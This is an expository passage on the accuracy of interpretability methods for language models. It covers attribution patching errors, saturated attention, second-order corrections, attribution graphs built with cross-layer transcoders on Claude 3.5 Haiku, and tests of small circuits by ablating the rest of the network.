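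Removing LayerNorm from GPT-2 Small didn't make attribution patching more accurate when Baroni and colleagues tested it on 480 name-completion prompts. Normalisation had seemed a likely source of error because it makes the gradient zero in the residual stream's own direction, even where a large replacement would change the output a lot. The test replaced the stream before each layer, where attribution patching was known to work poorly. Without LayerNorm, the average error was slightly larger than in the fine-tuned control, by 0.026 in units of the normalised logit difference, with a standard deviation of 0.082 across layers.

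The test covers one small model and one task, but it suggests that most of the error comes from the attention and MLP layers. The error can be large. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), the estimates for individual connections explained only 27% of the variance in the measured effects. The fitted line had a slope of 0.53, and the paper concludes that attribution patching makes effects look about twice as large as they are. But a weak correlation alone flattens a fitted line. An $R^2$ of 0.27 is a correlation of 0.52, so the slope would be about 0.52 if the estimates and the true effects had the same spread. The result is better evidence that the estimates are imprecise than that they are systematically too large.

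### Saturated attention

Kramár and colleagues traced many of the missed components to queries and keys that feed a saturated softmax. When a head gives nearly all its attention to one position, a small change in the score hardly changes the weight, so the gradient is close to zero. But removing whatever produced the high score can still move the head's attention elsewhere.

The earlier made-up induction example shows how bad this can get. In it, a previous-token head raised an induction head's attention to the right position from 0.1 to 0.9, which added 8 to the correct token's logit. The table gives the true fall in that logit when the previous-token head is removed, alongside three estimates of it. It also includes a case in which the ordinary attention weight is 0.999.

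| Ordinary weight on the right position | True fall | Frozen attention | Gradient | Gradient with second-order correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 8.00 | 0 | 3.95 | 10.91 |
| 0.999 | 8.99 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.50 |

As the induction head's attention becomes more concentrated, the previous-token head matters more, but the gradient captures less of its effect. Kramár and colleagues therefore calculate the new attention weights exactly and use the gradient only for what comes after. This greatly reduced the number of missed queries and keys. It removes the error from the softmax that the altered query or key feeds directly, but nonlinearities in later layers can still make the gradient inaccurate.

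Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, argue that those later layers cause most of the error. They expand the true effect of changing an activation by $\delta$ as

$$\text{effect} = g \cdot \delta + \tfrac12\, \delta^{\top} H \delta + \text{remainder},$$

where $g$ is the gradient and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives of the output. Attribution patching keeps only the first term. One can calculate the second without building the whole matrix, at about three times the cost of a backward pass.

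This curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times larger than the curvature of the altered neuron's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated ($r = 0.04$). Correcting the estimate with the neuron's own curvature produced errors above 750%, worse than making no correction.

A single second-order correction can also fail, as the last column of the table shows. It overshoots in the first row and still misses 94% of the effect in the second. Zhang and Wang therefore also split the change into smaller steps and recalculate both terms at each step. With five steps, this reduced the error by up to 82% in Llama-3.1-8B. To save computation, they propose correcting only estimates whose second-order term is large relative to the first-order term. In the second row it is 4.5 times as large, so their check would flag that estimate as unreliable.

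Saturation isn't equally important everywhere. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) measured the effect of replacing an entire activation vector, and 90% of the effect remained when the attention weights were frozen, so most of it must have passed through the information that heads copy and through the MLP layers. An attention weight that starts near zero can also make an effect appear suddenly, because the score of a small weight $\alpha$ must rise by about $\ln(1/\alpha)$ before the weight becomes large. For a weight of 0.001, that rise is 6.9.

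### Attribution graphs

In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues left the original model unchanged and built a more linear copy of it for each prompt. They studied an 18-layer research model and Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic.

They first replaced the MLP layers with a cross-layer transcoder, which consists of millions of learned units called features. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the output of that layer's MLP and all later ones. If $x^l$ is the stream that layer $l$'s features read and $f^l$ their activations, then

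$$f^{l} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\left(W_{\mathrm{enc}}^{l}\, x^{l}\right), \qquad \hat m^{l} = \sum_{k \le l} W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{k \to l} f^{k},$$

where $\hat m^l$ approximates the output of the layer's MLP, and JumpReLU outputs zero below a learned threshold. Training rewards both accurate reconstruction and having few features active at once. The largest version for the 18-layer model has 10 million features, of which an average of 88 are active on any token. People can often recognise what a feature responds to, such as the word "digital", whereas a single neuron may respond to several unrelated things.

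When Ameisen and colleagues ran the research model with these features in place of its MLP layers, its top prediction matched the original's on half of the test prompts. They had chosen prompts on which the original was right but less than 80% confident. Since small errors build up from layer to layer, they made three further changes when studying a single prompt:

1. They froze every attention pattern at its value in the ordinary run.
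2. They froze every normalisation scale in the same way.
3. They added back the difference $m^l - \hat m^l$ between each MLP's true output and the features' approximation of it.

The copy now reproduces every activation and logit of the original on that prompt. The input to each feature, before its threshold, is also an exact sum:

$$h_t = \sum_s f_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

where $s$ runs over earlier active features, token embeddings and the error terms from step 3. The weight $w_{s \to t}$ adds up every route from $s$ to $t$ through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads that passes through no other feature. Each term is like a direct logit attribution with a feature as the target instead of a token, and an attribution graph draws these terms as arrows.

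The error terms contain whatever the features failed to reproduce. They have arrows going out but none coming in, so the graph doesn't show where their contents came from. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the largest transcoder had a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%, compared with 11.5% for the research model. One graph was for a malware request disguised with scrambled spelling and capital letters. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error term, so the graph couldn't show how the model had recognised the request as one to refuse.

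### Comparing the graphs with interventions

The third step guarantees that the copy agrees with the model in the ordinary run, but not that the two work in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues tested whether they do by changing features in the original model.

One graph traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Some features handle the last digits and others the approximate size of the sum. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 to 9 but kept the same tens digit. By the same pattern, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should give 92, because 6 plus 6 ends in 2, but it gave 91. The routes for the last digit and the approximate size are partly separate, as the graph indicates, but the graph didn't predict the answer of 91.

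In a broader test on 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues removed each feature in each graph in turn. They compared the resulting change in later features with the influence the graph assigned to the removed feature along all its paths. The rank correlation was 0.72. The influence scores ignore signs, so this shows that the graphs are fairly good at ranking how strongly features affect each other, but not that they predict the direction or size of the effects.

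Ameisen and colleagues also made the same changes to the copy and the original and compared how the later residual streams responded. One layer later, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. With a cosine of 0.8, the error can't be below $1 - 0.8^2 = 0.36$, so the size of the copy's response is about right and most of the error is in its direction. The discrepancies grew over further layers, and the sizes became much less accurate. They suspect that the frozen normalisation scales are the cause, since a real model would rescale a stream that had become too long.

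These results are more favourable than a comparison with ordinary ablation would be. The experimenters also froze the original model's attention patterns, so the tests leave out any effect from changes in where heads attend. They held MLP outputs fixed across the layers where they intervened, which makes the graph's direct arrows almost certain to pass the test. The tests therefore mainly check whether a change spreads from one feature to the next as predicted. In the case studies, they usually tried several ranges of layers and reported the one with the largest effect. They often had to set features to negative multiples of their normal values, because setting them to zero changed too little.

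A companion study applied the method to nine behaviours of Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one of these behaviours, features for familiar people and questions suppress other features that would make the model decline to answer. The suppressed features are inactive in the ordinary run, so they don't appear in the graph unless someone adds them. A backup component involved in self-repair would be missing for the same reason if it were inactive in the ordinary run, although it could change the result of an ablation.

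### What the frozen parts leave out

The largest omission is how the model computes its attention patterns, which the graphs treat as frozen. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats "Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". The attribution graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally", but not to the earlier "Aunt", which is the reason the model attends to "Sally". On a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter "B" in the list of options, but doesn't show how the model identified that option as correct. Ameisen and colleagues write that such omissions make many of their graphs "essentially useless".

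Chen and colleagues also freeze attention weights in their linear graph, but they trace credit back through queries and keys. The softmax provides no natural way to divide that credit, so they give a third each to the query, the key and the value. With this rule, the graph recovered three connections that Wang and colleagues had established by path patching in the name-completion circuit, including the one from the S-inhibition heads to the name movers' queries. The expected type of head appeared in at least 95% of the traces, with a median rank of 3 or better. Because the equal split is a convention, the graph is better at identifying a route through attention than at measuring how much the route matters.

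Freezing the normalisation scales hides a smaller class of effects. If a feature behaved like a confidence neuron, the graph would show no influence from it on the choice between two tokens, even though ablating it in the original model would change their odds.

### Testing a small graph by ablating the rest

A graph that leaves out most of the network also implies that the omitted parts don't matter for the prediction. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) tested this in a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. They split each weight matrix into many pieces that each read one direction and write one direction. They trained the split so that the pieces a given input doesn't need can be removed, completely or partly, in any combination.

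To draw a graph, Bushnaq and colleagues multiplied the activation of one piece by the gradient of a second piece with respect to the first. They blocked the gradient through all other pieces so that only direct effects counted. They then looked for the pieces needed for a single prediction. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. When the prediction only had to hold with everything else removed, they found a graph of six pieces. It had two simple routes, one carrying the gender of "princess" and one responding to the verb "lost". When the prediction also had to hold under the most damaging partial removals that an optimiser could find, the graph had 150 pieces.

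| Treatment of pieces outside the graph | Probability of "her", six pieces | Probability of "her", 150 pieces |
|---|---|---|
| Removed completely | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| Removed by random amounts | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| Removed by the most damaging amounts found | below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

The six pieces are enough to produce "her" on their own. In the full model, some of the other pieces raise the probability of other words, and others counteract this effect. Removing both groups at once hides their opposing effects, much as removing the writer and its cleaners together hides the clean-up in gelu-4l. Their removal also explains why the six pieces alone give "her" a higher probability than the full model does.

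The most damaging removals are a severe test, because such combinations may never occur in an ordinary run. The larger graph does better on this test partly because the researchers selected it for that. Even so, its probability falls below the full model's, so it leaves out some of the computation.

In a second example, the full model predicts the closing bracket ">" after "< u , v" with a probability of 0.547. Ablating the outputs of one early attention layer that appear in the graph for this prediction lowered the full model's probability to 0.015. When Bushnaq and colleagues ablated the same outputs after removing everything outside the graph, the probability stayed at about 1.000, so the attention layer would have seemed unnecessary. When they instead removed only part of what was outside the graph, choosing the most damaging removals, the probability fell to 0.021, close to the result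 in the full model.
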